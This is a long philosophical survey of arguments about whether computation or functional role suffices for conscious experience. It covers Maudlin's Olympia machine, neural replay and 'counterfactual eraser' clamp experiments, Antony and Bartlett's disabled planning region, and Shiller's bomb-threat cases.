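The sufficiency condition implies that Olympia has a toothache, because it has the right program and goes through the right states on the right tape. The necessity condition implies that the arm without the copies of Klara does not have one. But the arm does exactly the same thing with or without the copies, so the supervenience thesis implies that either both runs involve a toothache or neither does. At least one of the three claims is therefore false.

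Removing so much machinery might alter the physical activity somehow, but Maudlin has two variations in which the change is tiny. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy without touching them. If a float moved and pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal. No float moves, but Olympia no longer has the right conditionals, so by the necessity condition it has no toothache. In the second, someone runs Olympia repeatedly while the chains slowly rust, until one day they are too weak to pull out the blocks. Nothing pulls on the chains, and nothing else about the run is different, but by the same condition there is no toothache from that day on.

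A computationalist could insist that the physical activity does change, because different conditionals are true of it. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows the same path, and a physicist would explain that path in the same way. The only difference is where the ball would have gone after a different push. Maudlin adds that if this made the activity different, even a dualist could accept the supervenience thesis by stipulating that any change in an immaterial mind counts as a change in physical activity.

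It seems better for the computationalist to reject the thesis. As with Henry's whole brain, the physical condition of the whole machine may still determine whether it has a toothache, since Olympia with strong chains and Olympia with rusted ones differ physically. Maudlin accepts that conditionals depend on the entire physical state of a system, but he finds it inexplicable that a piece of metal that never touches anything could be the part of that state that makes the difference.

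He applies the point to brains. Suppose researchers record the firing of every neuron, and two recordings of a person match exactly. They would infer that the person had the same experience both times. But someone may have cut a synapse between the two recordings, one that none of the active neurons used. A computationalist has to allow that the person was conscious during the first recording and not the second. Antony and Shiller raise the same problem with larger pieces of brain.

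This example is less damaging than the rusted chains. A computationalist can say that many slightly different programs are each enough for a toothache, so one synapse would hardly ever matter. But cutting more and more unused synapses would eventually produce a program that isn't enough for a toothache, even though the person's actual brain activity would be the same throughout.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions the philosopher Colin Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably block brain mechanisms that would otherwise have become active. If so, they change the brain's activity as well as its dispositions, so we can't tell from anaesthesia which of the two changes removes experience.

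Rejecting the supervenience thesis also weakens a popular argument for computationalism. Computationalists often ask us to imagine a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that send and receive the same signals. They say it surely can't matter whether silicon or protein carries the impulses. Maudlin thinks this appeals to the same kind of intuition as his own argument. If an untouched piece of metal can end a toothache, it is hard to be confident that replacing every nerve fibre with copper wire would not do the same.

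He allows that silicon and hydraulic brains may have experiences, and that having a certain program may be necessary for an experience. He also allows for a functionalism about actual causes, on which Henry's toothache depends on what his neurons are doing to each other at 12:05. He argues only against the more abstract idea that information flow is all that matters. A strong, slack chain carries information to a copy of Klara because it would have pulled out the block if the trough had been different, while a rusted chain carries none, even though equally little is happening in both.

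Maudlin also argues that intelligence and understanding can't consist in running a program, since if they did, hanging the metal among the gears would make Olympia solve the same problem stupidly instead of intelligently. This is less convincing, because we do judge whether a chess player found a good move by skill or luck partly by what the player would have done in other positions. It is much stranger to say that whether a tooth hurts now depends on what would have happened in other situations.

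### Denying that Olympia runs the program

The earliest replies accept that a toothache requires a computation but deny that Olympia performs the right one. Barnes argued in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that the input to a computation must be an active cause of the computational activity. In Klara, the water in a trough lifts a float and so helps determine what the gears do next, whereas in Olympia the water holds up a released float but has no effect on the arm. Klara is like a student who adds up a column of figures, and Olympia is like one who copies the total from an answer sheet while a teacher stands by to do the sum if any figure has changed.

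But Olympia would meet this condition if the arm stopped at every trough and moved on only when a lever detected the expected water level. The troughs would then be an active cause of each movement, and the copies of Klara would still be idle. Barnes could require the input to select among several possible next steps rather than just allow one, but then the other steps would matter again, along with the parts that would have carried them out.

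Klein's *Olympia and Other O-Machines* grants that Olympia computes but classes it as an O-machine. O-machines, which Alan Turing described, can consult an oracle that supplies answers without working them out. As *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) explains the objection, Olympia's oracle is a stored record of an earlier computation, and a machine that consults such a record may not be the kind of machine on which an experience depends.

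Klein tells the classes apart by asking where someone could intervene on a machine's basic operations. If a mechanic turned Klara's gears from B to C just before the third trough, Klara would drain the third trough and leave the fourth full. Olympia's arm has no such gears. Its "state" is just its position, so a mechanic could change it only by moving the arm to another trough.

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle likewise accuses Maudlin of misunderstanding the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Klara and Olympia can produce the same output for every input and still compute it in different steps.

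These replies seem right about Olympia, whose arm plainly doesn't do what Klara does. But accepting them means giving up the sufficiency condition as Maudlin states it, which covers any machine with the right program, however it works. A computationalist who gives it up must say which features of a machine's construction matter and why those features still count as computational. If the parts must actually affect one another in a certain pattern, the resulting view is close to the functionalism about actual causes that Maudlin was prepared to accept.

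*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) tries to say which features matter. A computation counts only if the division of the system into states is intrinsic to it, and a component doesn't enter into that division if removing it would leave the present dynamics untouched. The paper uses this one condition for two purposes. A bare replay fails because it has too few conditionals. Olympia fails because inactive structure carries the conditionals that it does have. (The paper gives the "armature" as Olympia's idle component. In Maudlin's design the arm is the part that moves, and the copies of Klara are idle.)

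Brains also have idle parts, which creates a difficulty for this test. If removing some quiet tissue would not change the present dynamics of Henry's brain, the test implies that the tissue is not part of the computation. The active neurons must then supply all the conditionals that his toothache requires. Perhaps they do, since a firing neuron would usually have responded differently to different signals. But then the test implies that Henry could have his toothache without the planning regions, which many functionalists would deny.

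### How many inputs a machine must handle

In 2008 Klein offered computationalists a way to keep the supervenience thesis. He called Maudlin's puzzle the superfluous structure problem and argued that computing does not require the superfluous structure. A lump of sugar dissolving in tea exercises a disposition whether or not it would also have dissolved in some other liquid. Similarly, Klein held that computational activity depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. On this view, a machine can run a program on some inputs even if it would break down on others. If a mechanic removed the parts of Klara that a run doesn't use, Klara would still perform the same computation.

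*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) similarly concludes that a computer that "derails" on the wrong input still performs some computations, perhaps enough for experience, as long as it checks at every step whether it has derailed. A system that only replays the right activity, as a film does, performs no interesting computations.

Unlike Klein, this paper argues against the idea that experience depends on activity alone. It describes an electronic device that simulates a grid of cells, but whose switches are piled in a random heap, with extra wires carrying unrelated signals. An observer could learn little about the simulated grid from which switches are on. To reconstruct the grid from the activity in the wires, the observer would have to trace which switches affect which others. So if the heap had an experience because of the simulated grid, the causal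 connections would have to matter as well as the pattern of activity.

Both proposals need a limit on how much of a machine can be missing. Suppose that Olympia's chains break one at a time, starting at the fourth trough. With all the chains intact, Olympia has Klara's program and goes through the right states for all 16 ways of filling the troughs. After the first break, it goes wrong only if the first three troughs match the recording and the fourth does not, so it is right for 15. Further breaks reduce this to 13, then 9, then 1, when Olympia merely replays the recording. Whichever number a computationalist picks as the minimum, the toothache ends when a particular slack chain breaks.

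Klein would probably say that Olympia is the wrong case, because the dispositions of the active parts are what matter. But the same problem arises for Klara. When Klara reaches the fourth trough in state C, its gears exercise a disposition to drain a full trough. If they must also have the disposition to stay in C at an empty trough, the toothache depends on a disposition that the run never uses. If they need not have it, it is hard to see why a falling rock fails to qualify, since at each stage of its fall it too has a disposition to go on to the next. Requiring some sensitivity to other inputs excludes rocks, but it also makes the experience depend on unused dispositions. Bartlett argued in 2012 that Klein's attempt to save computational theories of experience fails.

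### Deleting the unused states

The computer scientist Mark Bishop turned this dilemma into a gradual process in 2002. He imagined a robot whose program is supposedly enough for an experience of red. If we know every input the robot will receive over some period, we can delete the program's unused alternatives one at a time until only a fixed sequence of states is left. If the experience remains, then a fixed sequence is enough for it, and under Putnam's labels, a rock goes through that sequence too. If the experience disappears along the way, then deleting a state the robot never enters has changed what the robot feels. Bishop thought this absurd, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for an experience.

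In the small example, Klara's run uses only four of the six entries in the table, because it never meets an empty trough in state A or state C. Deleting the other two entries does not yet produce a replay, because state B still responds differently to full and empty troughs. To get a fixed sequence, one has to write out the run step by step and delete the alternative at every step. Much of the computing may therefore survive the early deletions, though none remains once every alternative is gone.

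Bishop was arguing against Chalmers, whose answer to Putnam relies on conditionals. Chalmers had defended functionalism by imagining a person whose neurons are gradually replaced with silicon. If the experiences faded, the person would still sincerely report vivid colours and be badly wrong about their own experience, which Chalmers thought implausible. Bishop's deletions look similar, since the robot keeps reporting red in the same words.

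Chalmers can reply that, on his definition of implementation, silicon replacement preserves every causal transition, used or unused, so the person's organization stays the same. Bishop's deletions remove transitions, which changes the organization, and a theory that ties experience to organization allows the experience to change too. This reply is consistent, and it also makes sense of the robot's reports. Near the end of the process, the robot would say "red" whatever was in front of it, so it is no longer judging anything and can't be mistaken about its experience.

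But this doesn't explain why the unused transitions should affect how anything feels. Chalmers can reply that causation involves conditionals, because part of what it means for one state to cause another is that the second would not have occurred without the first. That is a good reason to keep the conditionals about whether each actual step would have happened without the one before it, but a weaker reason to keep those about what the robot would have done three steps after an input that never came.

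### Neurons that fire on schedule

Arnold Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" (1981) describes a similar process carried out on a man's brain. Scientists first stretch the connections between the neurons, which spreads the brain out but preserves its pattern of activity. To avoid delays over the longer distances, they then cut the connections and attach an "impulse cartridge" to each neuron, which stimulates it when its neighbours would have. Finally they scatter the neurons across the universe, and every neuron still fires on schedule. If experience depended only on the pattern of firing, the man would still be having his experience.

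Zuboff meant this to discredit the idea that the state of a person's nervous system controls their experience. Maudlin replies that the story creates no problem for computationalists. In the original brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A hadn't. Once the cartridges are in place, B fires regardless of what A does, so the scattered brain no longer runs the same program. He also questions whether the pattern survives. If a surgeon swapped two of Henry's neurons and each took over the other's connections, each would have to fire when the other used to for the pattern to stay the same. A neuron's causal role determines its place in the pattern, and no neuron in the scattered brain has a causal role.

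In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) revised the story using techniques that exist on a small scale. They imagine recording every impulse, or action potential, in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then imagine changing her brain in three steps, and after each one they ask whether she still experiences green.

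First, they play the recording back into her neurons with a voltage clamp, an amplifier that makes a cell's voltage follow a set course regardless of other influences. The neurons fire as before and she presses the button, but no neuron now causes another to fire. Next, they use light to block the synapses throughout her brain. This doesn't change the firing, because the clamps already control it. Last, they cut out her visual cortex and replay the recording into both the cortex and the rest of her brain. If she still experiences green after that, further cuts shouldn't matter either, and the process ends with Zuboff's scattered brain.

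Physiologists have clamped single cells in this way. When they replayed a recorded impulse into one side of a squid's giant synapse, the other side responded almost as it had to the original. Clamping a whole brain would be much harder. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues cited had 65,536 channels, or about one for every 1.3 million neurons in a human brain.

They also work out when, on various theories, the woman would stop experiencing green:

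| Theory | What experience depends on | When the experience would end |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's theory | Firing of particular neurons | Never |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between areas of cortex | Never, if feedback matters only because it makes neurons fire |
| Global workspace and higher-order theories | Broadcasting information through the brain, or representing one's own mental states | Not necessarily at any step |
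| Electromagnetic field theories | The shape of the brain's field | Step 3 |
| Integrated information theory | The neurons' power to affect each other | Step 1 |

The entry for global workspace theories is doubtful. Broadcasting information means making it available to other systems that can use it. During the replay, activity in the woman's visual cortex has no effect on her language or planning areas, so the pattern looks like broadcasting, but no other system receives the information. Supporters of these theories can say that the experience ends at step 1. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep* (2022) also denies that the replay challenges the major theories. It discusses an earlier version of the paper and a similar case by the neuroscientist Anna Schapiro.

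Gidon and colleagues think this answer has a drawback, because the same brain activity would then produce an experience on one occasion and none on the other. But only the firing is the same, since currents through the synapses cause it in the original event and currents from electrodes cause it in the replay. Even someone who accepts Maudlin's supervenience thesis can say that these are different physical activities. The replay is a serious problem only for theories on which the pattern of firing is enough for experience, whatever causes the firing.

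They also compare the brain with the heart. If someone recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and replayed it, the heart would still pump blood, and they ask why a brain should be different. One answer is that pumping requires only that the muscle squeeze the blood, while other activities require the parts to respond to one another. If someone played the two halves of a recorded telephone call into two telephones, the lines would carry the same sounds, but there would be no conversation. Nobody has shown whether experience requires the parts of the brain to respond to one another in this way.

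Visual prostheses might eventually provide some evidence. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already make blind people see shapes and colours. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, then using electrodes to replay recorded activity in a larger and larger area should at some point make the patient's vision worse. The patient could report the change as long as the electrodes didn't control the rest of the brain. If they controlled the whole brain, the patient couldn't report it, because the recording would determine the report as well. Present devices control far too few neurons to test the prediction.

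### A clamp that does nothing

In the 2022 replay, the clamps take over the work of the synapses. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) avoid this in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, which simulates a network of five neurons with two inputs. A green light turned on both inputs, and all five neurons fired. A red or blue light turned on only one input, and a single neuron fired. The researchers recorded the response to green, then connected a clamp that compared each neuron's voltage with the recording and injected current only to correct a mismatch.

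When Gidon and colleagues showed the network a red light with the clamp on, the clamp supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it a green light, the clamp injected no current, and the neurons made one another fire just as they would have without it. But with the clamp on, the network could not have responded differently to another colour, so they call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that if a computation like this one were enough for an experience of green, then switching on a device that does nothing to the neurons would change or remove the experience.

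The case resembles one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. A man called Jones has a hidden device in his brain that will make him commit a certain act if he shows signs of changing his mind. He commits the act on his own, so the device never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Many people share this judgement. It doesn't settle whether the idle clamp is relevant to experience, however tempting the comparison, because whether someone is responsible for an act is a separate question from whether the act involves an experience.

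The simulation demonstrates something about currents, but readers have to imagine the experience, since five simulated neurons presumably have none. Even as a thought experiment, it is weaker than Olympia in one way, because the clamp continuously measures every neuron's voltage. It is therefore active and in contact with the system, while the metal between Klara's gears touches nothing. In living tissue, the clamp would also almost always be injecting some current. Random molecular noise would prevent a brain from responding to the same green light in exactly the same way twice, so the clamp would have to cancel the new noise and restore the old.

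Supporters of integrated information theory can accept that the clamp reduces or removes the experience. Their theory measures consciousness by what the parts of a system can do to one another, so a brain could in principle be conscious while all its neurons were silent. The theory therefore contradicts Maudlin's supervenience thesis.

Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience may depend instead on "natural" counterfactuals. These are dispositions that living tissue has because of its composition, structure and dynamics, and nobody can erase them without physically changing the tissue. This would explain why an external clamp doesn't affect what Henry feels. But cutting an unused synapse physically changes the brain, just as rust physically changes a chain. So if natural counterfactuals matter, Henry's toothache could still depend on a synapse that carries no signal while his tooth hurts.

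## Whether inactive brain regions and unrealised threats can matter

Maudlin thought his argument did not apply to non-computational forms of functionalism. But any functionalist who defines a toothache partly by what it tends to cause relies on parts of the brain that would respond to it, and on most occasions some of those parts are inactive. In *Against Functionalist Theories of Consciousness* (1994), the philosopher Michael Antony used this fact to extend the objection to functional roles in general. Bartlett retells Antony's case and tries to repair a weakness in it.

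Functionalists usually claim that having a state with the right role is both sufficient and necessary for an experience. Block challenges sufficiency with his billion people, who supposedly have the role without the experience. Antony and Bartlett challenge necessity by describing someone who loses the role and keeps the experience. Many philosophers who aren't functionalists also accept that the role is necessary. Michael Tye holds that an experience must be "poised" to affect beliefs and desires, and Peter Carruthers holds that it must be disposed to cause thoughts about itself.

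### Sam's planning region

Sam starts to feel pain at time t1, when a region of his brain becomes active. A signal sets off from this pain region towards the region that plans actions, where it would make Sam think of fetching aspirin. At t2, when the signal is halfway there, an imaginary device instantly disables the planning region. If the two regions are six centimetres apart and the signal travels at six metres per second, t2 comes five milliseconds after t1.

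The activity in the pain region at t2 is the same as it would have been without the device, because the planning region had not yet received anything from the pain region or sent anything back. But the activity can no longer cause planning. If pain requires a disposition to cause planning, Sam's pain ends at t2 because the device disabled tissue that was not affecting the pain region's activity.

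Antony first argues that the activity in the pain region loses the functional role of pain at t2, and then that Sam is still in pain. If both are true, the role isn't necessary for pain.

The argument needs only two sets of brain regions far enough apart for signals to pass between them and for one set to fail alone. It therefore still works if, as a neuroscientist may object, brains have no single pain region or planning region. Doctors can already shut down one hemisphere by injecting sodium amobarbital into a carotid artery, as they do in the Wada test to locate a patient's language and memory functions. Antony's device would have to be much faster and more precise, but it seems consistent with the laws of nature.

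A functionalist may also say that losing one disposition is not enough to end a pain. Antony answers that the device can disable as many regions as the functionalist thinks necessary. This answer works for his own version of the case, but it creates a problem for Bartlett's.

### The vase in bubble wrap

A functionalist could deny that the activity loses its disposition. A fragile vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap won't break when dropped, but it is still fragile. Perhaps Sam's brain activity is likewise still disposed to cause planning, and the damage elsewhere only prevents it from doing so.

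Work on dispositions in general gives this reply some support. According to the simple conditional analysis, which *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes from David Lewis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. C. B. Martin showed that the conditional is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disposition. A glass in protective packing is fragile even though it would survive a blow. A "Hater of Styrofoam" might destroy a styrofoam cup whenever anyone struck it, but the cup would still not be fragile. So pointing out that Sam would no longer plan anything is not enough to refute a functionalist.

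Antony replies that this way of keeping the disposition lets almost anything realize pain, even the temperature of his coffee cup. The vase's fragility depends on its glass, and the vase will break if struck once someone removes the wrapping. The activity in Sam's pain region, by contrast, led to planning only with a working planning region at the other end. To say that the disposition survives, a functionalist has to count what would happen if someone restored that region. But if we may also count what would happen after enough rewiring, the coffee cup is disposed to cause planning too.

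A rule that allows small repairs and excludes large ones would distinguish reversing a drug from building a mind around a cup, which is a much larger change. But it would also make whether Sam is in pain depend on how easily someone could undo the damage, which seems no more relevant than the planning region did.

Bartlett notes a possible exception. If biology defines functional roles, as teleofunctionalist theories hold, the activity might keep its role when all its connections fail, as a blocked heart still has the function of pumping. He objects that the same activity would then apparently be pain even in a jar. If evolution can give a state its role in this way, that role depends on the distant past.

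### A constraint on changes in experience

Most functionalists can accept that the device removes the role, but they will deny that the pain survives. Antony supports the claim that it survives with the intuition that interfering with parts a system isn't using cannot affect what it is experiencing at that moment. Bartlett shares the intuition but doesn't think it can persuade a functionalist. Observations of brains suggest at best that neural activity is necessary for experience, not that it is sufficient. On the functionalist view, the readiness of the planning region is part of the pain's total realizer, so disabling the region removes part of what Sam's pain consists in.

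Bartlett therefore looks for a premise that functionalists already accept. This premise, which he calls the Constraint on Experiential Change, is that if someone is attending to a current experience, changes in the experience "will cause immediate change" in the person's dispositions to thought, emotion or behaviour. For example, if Henry's toothache suddenly eases when a doctor has asked him to rate it, he becomes disposed to give a lower number. The Constraint is only that changes in the experience affect such dispositions, not that the experience consists in them.

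The restriction to attended experiences avoids some apparent counterexamples. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count basketball passes in a video, and many failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Whether or not they experienced the gorilla, they weren't attending to it. Putnam's imaginary "super-spartans", who train themselves to show no sign of pain, are not a counterexample either. If they attend to a pain, they are still disposed to talk about it but have learned to hold back.

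Bartlett then supposes that Sam's pain is making him grimace, and that the planning region plays no part in causing the grimace. Bartlett compares Sam to a car. Pressing the brake pedal pushes the pads against the discs, and a switch under the pedal turns on the tail-lights. This state of the brakes counts as braking partly because the car can slow its wheels, but the wheels don't turn on the lights. If a mechanic took the wheels off, pressing the pedal would still turn on the lights.

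The argument is then:

1. Disabling the planning region cannot immediately stop Sam from grimacing.
2. Ending his pain would very likely stop him from grimacing immediately.
3. So disabling the planning region cannot end his pain.
4. So Sam is still in pain after t2.

A functionalist could resist step 1 by including in the total realizer only those parts of the brain that influence every typical effect of the pain. This would exclude the planning region if it has no influence on the grimace. Bartlett replies that this might leave only the core realizer, so that activity in one region would be enough for pain whatever its effects, and functional roles would no longer be necessary. That conclusion is too quick, because the active tissue contains many neurons that affect one another, and a functionalist could say that the role of pain lies in that organization. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism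 and Simulated Consciousness* argues similarly about computation that idle parts do not carry the relevant alternatives at all. The drawback is that pain would no longer consist in its familiar connections with planning, moaning and wanting relief.

Step 2 needs more scrutiny. A functionalist can say that at t2 Sam goes from pain to a different state that also causes grimacing. Bartlett calls this state "schmain" and asks why it should have the same effects if it isn't painful. The functionalist would have to predict that surgeons could use the procedure to end the pain of hundreds of people and that none of them would relax their face. Bartlett considers this a "remarkably bold empirical conjecture".

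But Bartlett also predicts that all these people will go on grimacing, because the device doesn't affect the tissue that controls their faces. He and the functionalist disagree only about whether these people are in pain, which a surgeon couldn't observe.

Bartlett's own comparison with the car also undermines his argument. Normally, if a car stops braking, its tail-lights go off, because the driver has lifted the pedal. Taking off the wheels cannot turn off the lights, so by the same reasoning it cannot stop the car from braking. Yet Bartlett agrees that the wheels are part of the total realizer of braking. The reasoning fails because what we know about lights and braking comes from cases in which the brakes themselves changed. Everyday evidence for the Constraint likewise comes from cases in which the active tissue changed, so a functionalist can accept the Constraint in those cases and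 deny that it covers Sam. Bartlett can reply that pain, unlike braking, is something Sam feels and not just a way of classifying his brain. Many people will agree, but this reply is close to assuming the conclusion.

The argument also depends on how much the device has to disable. A functionalist could say that Sam is in pain as long as the activity can still cause most of its usual effects. Losing the planning region then wouldn't end the pain, and Bartlett would have to disable more. If he had to disable the control of Sam's face and voice as well, step 1 would be false, because the grimace would stop. Antony's version can still disable all those regions before any signal reaches them, but it depends on the intuition that Bartlett wanted to replace.

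Asked immediately after the damage whether his tooth hurts, Sam says yes and means it. An injection that numbed the nerve would change his answer, so it isn't fixed in advance, unlike the answer of Bishop's robot once the deletions were complete. Sam's report therefore depends on the same activity in the same way as before. A functionalist who says that the pain has gone must accept the uncomfortable conclusion that damage to an unrelated region has made this report false.

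Brain injuries provide only indirect evidence. Bartlett knew of no studies in which damage to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had left patients unable to feel pain. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons cut connections to the frontal lobes of some patients with severe chronic pain, and many of these patients said afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer troubled them. A functionalist might say that they lost part of pain's functional role and with it part of the pain. But such operations also change which neurons are active, so they don't show what disabling unused tissue would do.

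### A bomb that never explodes

Because the device changes Sam's brain at t2, a functionalist can still say that the condition of the whole brain determines whether he is in pain. In "Bomb Threats for Functionalists" (listed on PhilPeople as forthcoming in *Erkenntnis*), the philosopher Derek Shiller describes a case that threatens even this claim. He asks why influences that disrupt a person's functional patterns don't remove the person's consciousness.

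*On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, an unsigned 2026 post on the Substack *Meditations on Digital Minds*, sets out Shiller's case and replies to it. In *Introduction to Meditations on Digital Minds*, the Substack's author claims to be a senior research fellow in philosophy at Oxford who has worked on digital minds and theories of consciousness. These details match the website of Saad, whose account of the base of an experience came up earlier, so he is probably the author, though neither page confirms it.

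In Shiller's case, an ordinary person stands beside a bomb that has a high chance of exploding every millisecond and would vaporise the person's whole brain if it did. By luck, it never explodes. The person's brain goes through the same states it would have without the bomb, and nearly everyone would say that the person is conscious.

Suppose that the bystander is Henry with his toothache, and that the chance of an explosion is 1% per millisecond. His chance of surviving the next 300 milliseconds is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or

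0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

which is about 5%. Over a whole second it is about one in 23,000. If Henry would normally have had a 90% chance of starting to reach for an offered aspirin within 300 milliseconds, he now has a chance of about 4%. If a functionalist defines his toothache by such probabilities, he barely has one. What he would most probably have done, if someone had offered him an aspirin, is turn to vapour.

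Shiller makes the bomb sensitive to tiny vibrations in the air, which would have been different if anyone had spoken or moved differently. So we can't infer from the bomb's staying quiet what it would have done if someone had offered aspirin. This blocks the possible objection that, because the bomb didn't explode, we should imagine the offer with the bomb still quiet.

The problem looks smaller over a short enough interval. In a hundredth of a millisecond, the bomb changes Henry's chances by only about one part in 10,000, and a still shorter interval can offset a higher risk. Henry is also almost certain to die within the next 100 years, but nobody thinks this affects his toothache now. So a functionalist could define Henry's organization by the rates at which his neurons tend to change from instant to instant, and treat the bomb as adding one more rate.

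But a functional role extends over longer times than that. Hearing an offer and reaching for a pill takes several hundred milliseconds. When we use the instantaneous rates to work out what Henry is disposed to do over that period, including the explosions brings back the 4%. If we leave them out and consider only the cases in which he survives, all the usual probabilities return. The functionalist then has to explain why explosions may be left out when other things that would interrupt a brain may not.

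### Which influences to ignore

According to the commentary, Shiller considers five answers. One is to ignore all external forces when describing a brain's organization. This would exclude the bomb, but a brain also needs external forces, such as the pressure of its surroundings, to work at all. Shiller's *Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness* (2024) had proposed that the parts of a conscious system must play their roles through internal causal powers. In the bomb case, it is difficult to describe what those powers would do without assuming any external conditions.

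Another option is to ignore only abnormal forces, such as a bomb, and still count normal ones, such as air pressure. But if "normal" means common in the population or in our evolutionary past, a person's experience depends on what happens to other people or what happened to distant ancestors. A functionalist might instead count as normal any conditions that the brain's construction tolerates. Divers can think while breathing a mixture of helium and oxygen, although their ancestors never breathed it. This avoids the appeal to history, but it requires an independent account of when a brain is working properly, which is part of what functionalists were trying to define.

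A third proposal is to ignore destructive forces when working out the probabilities. Shiller replies with the example of a device that is very likely to apply magnetic stimulation to someone's visual cortex, altering what the person sees, but happens to stay off. Magnetic stimulation need not destroy anything, yet the threat of it disrupts the probabilities just as the bomb does. If "destructive" means only "contrary to normal functioning", the proposal again needs an account of what is normal.

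A fourth proposal holds fixed the forces actually acting on the system. The bomb exerts none, so it makes no difference. But some systems may work only because outside forces vary. For example, doctors could treat a patient with a severed pathway between two brain regions by bridging the gap with a radio relay worn on a belt. When the first region is active, the relay stimulates the second, and the patient behaves normally. If we hold the relay's actual signals fixed, the second region would receive the same stimulation whatever the first one did. On this proposal, the two regions have no functional connection, and the patient might not count as conscious at all.

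The last proposal, which returns to the vase example, is that the bomb may not remove Henry's dispositions but only threaten to prevent him from showing them. Shiller doubts that there is always a fact about whether a disposition is gone or only prevented from showing. When we call someone quick to anger, we group many situations together for convenience, and there may be no definite answer to whether a sedative would remove the trait or just hide it. The commentary replies that functionalists could rely on better-defined dispositions, or accept that it is sometimes indefinite whether someone is conscious. It also suggests counting only dispositions that depend on the system's internal features.

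This suggestion fits both cases so far. Sam's brain loses a disposition at t2 because its internal condition changes, while Henry's brain keeps all its dispositions because the bomb is outside it. Antony's objection about the coffee cup doesn't apply, because Henry already has his planning regions and nobody needs to add them. A functionalist who takes the whole brain as the local region, and assumes ordinary conditions outside it, can therefore say that Sam's pain may have gone and that Henry's is still there.

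In Shiller's version, which is aimed at this reply, a person has tiny bombs at the synapses of their brain, each with a high chance of going off in every millisecond. Any one of them would vaporise the person, but none ever goes off. The bombs are internal features, so they drastically change the dispositions that depend on internal features. Most people will still want to say that the person is conscious.

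A functionalist could reply that the brain with bombs in it is not a duplicate of an ordinary brain, so denying it experience doesn't violate locality at the scale of the whole brain. The bombs are then like the metal between Klara's gears, which changes what the machine can do even though it never touches anything. But if standing beside the external bomb made someone lose consciousness, two exact duplicates of a brain would differ in experience because of an object outside the brain. The external bomb is therefore the greater threat to locality, although functionalists would find the internal ones harder to exclude.

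The commentary argues that we need evidence for these judgements, however obvious they seem, because we can imagine any given brain state with or without experience. Its evidence about the external bomb is that people stay conscious in sport, driving and combat, where the surroundings constantly alter what their brains are likely to do next. It acknowledges that bombs at the synapses are much further from anything we have observed.

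Even the external bomb is very different from ordinary danger. A soldier with a 10% chance of being killed in the next hour has less than one chance in 100,000 of being killed in the next 300 milliseconds. Someone who survives a faulty grenade seems closer to Shiller's bystander, but if its fuse was broken, the grenade was never likely to explode. The survivor's memory also wouldn't show whether the danger had affected their experience. If Henry had felt nothing during the 300 milliseconds beside the bomb, his brain would still have formed the same memories, and he would later give the same account of his toothache.

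### Experience without unused dispositions

The commentary's main proposal is that functionalists should stop relying on unused dispositions. An experience would depend on "manifest" causal relations, those between actual causes and their actual effects. Henry would still normally be disposed to take an aspirin, but that disposition wouldn't be part of what makes his state a toothache.

Maudlin said his argument left room for a functionalism about actual causes, and such a view yields the answers most people want. On this view, Henry has a toothache both when the bomb is beside him and when there are bombs at his synapses. Sam's pain continues after t2, at least until the missing response from the planning region makes a difference. Switching on a clamp that injects no current doesn't alter an experience of green. But when clamps make every neuron fire on schedule, the neurons no longer cause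 one another to fire, so the experience may well end.

Shiller objects in advance that functionalists need the structures that support unused transitions, because otherwise even walls would count as running programs. According to the commentary, there are other ways to exclude a wall. A wall and a laptop running a word processor differ in how their parts actually affect one another, regardless of how anyone labels the parts. Actual causal relations also support some conditionals, such as that one neuron wouldn't have fired without another. The proposal discards only conditionals about responses to things that never happened.

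Inactive neurons are hard to discount because many neurons work by inhibiting others. A neuron in Henry's cortex may fire at 12:05 partly because an inhibitory neuron stayed silent. If that silence is one of the actual causes, the idle neuron is part of the causal pattern. Suppose a surgeon had disabled the inhibitory neuron just before 12:05. It would still have been silent, and everything else would have happened in the same way. A functionalist about actual causes then has to say whether a neuron that could have fired and didn't makes a different contribution from one that couldn't. Saying that it does brings back unused dispositions, so denying it seems better, but that requires an account of causation by absences that doesn't depend on what the absent thing would have done.

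A similar difficulty arises over which experience someone has. A pattern of activity might be an experience of red partly because a green light would have produced a different pattern. A functionalist who counts only actual causes can't use that contrast. The form of the activity may be enough to distinguish red from green, but relying on it brings the view closer to the brain-state identity theory.

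The proposal also separates theories that people often group together. According to the commentary, attentional and recurrent processing theories naturally concern actual causal activity, whereas some versions of global workspace and higher-order theories concern dispositions. The commentary describes the bomb as a problem for many non-functionalists too. A theorist who requires living tissue for experience may also require that the tissue make information available to other systems, and availability is a disposition.

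According to the commentary, the bomb is evidence against computational functionalism, though far from decisive, because running a program requires the right responses even to inputs that never arrive. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* adds that this reliability is what makes computers generally useful as tools. A tool's usefulness depends on how it would respond to future inputs, but it doesn't follow that a present experience does too. The commentary also says that if actual causal activity is what matters, AI systems should be somewhat easier to study for signs of consciousness, because researchers can observe activity more easily than dispositions.

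### Experience as the best interpretation

The commentary offers functionalists a second way out, called interpretationism. On this view, a person has whichever experiences the best interpretation of their functional states would assign to them. The best interpretation is the one that best balances simplicity with making the person rational. If Henry is holding his jaw, complaining and asking for a dentist, we can make sense of this by supposing that he has a toothache, but not by supposing that he feels a pleasant warmth.

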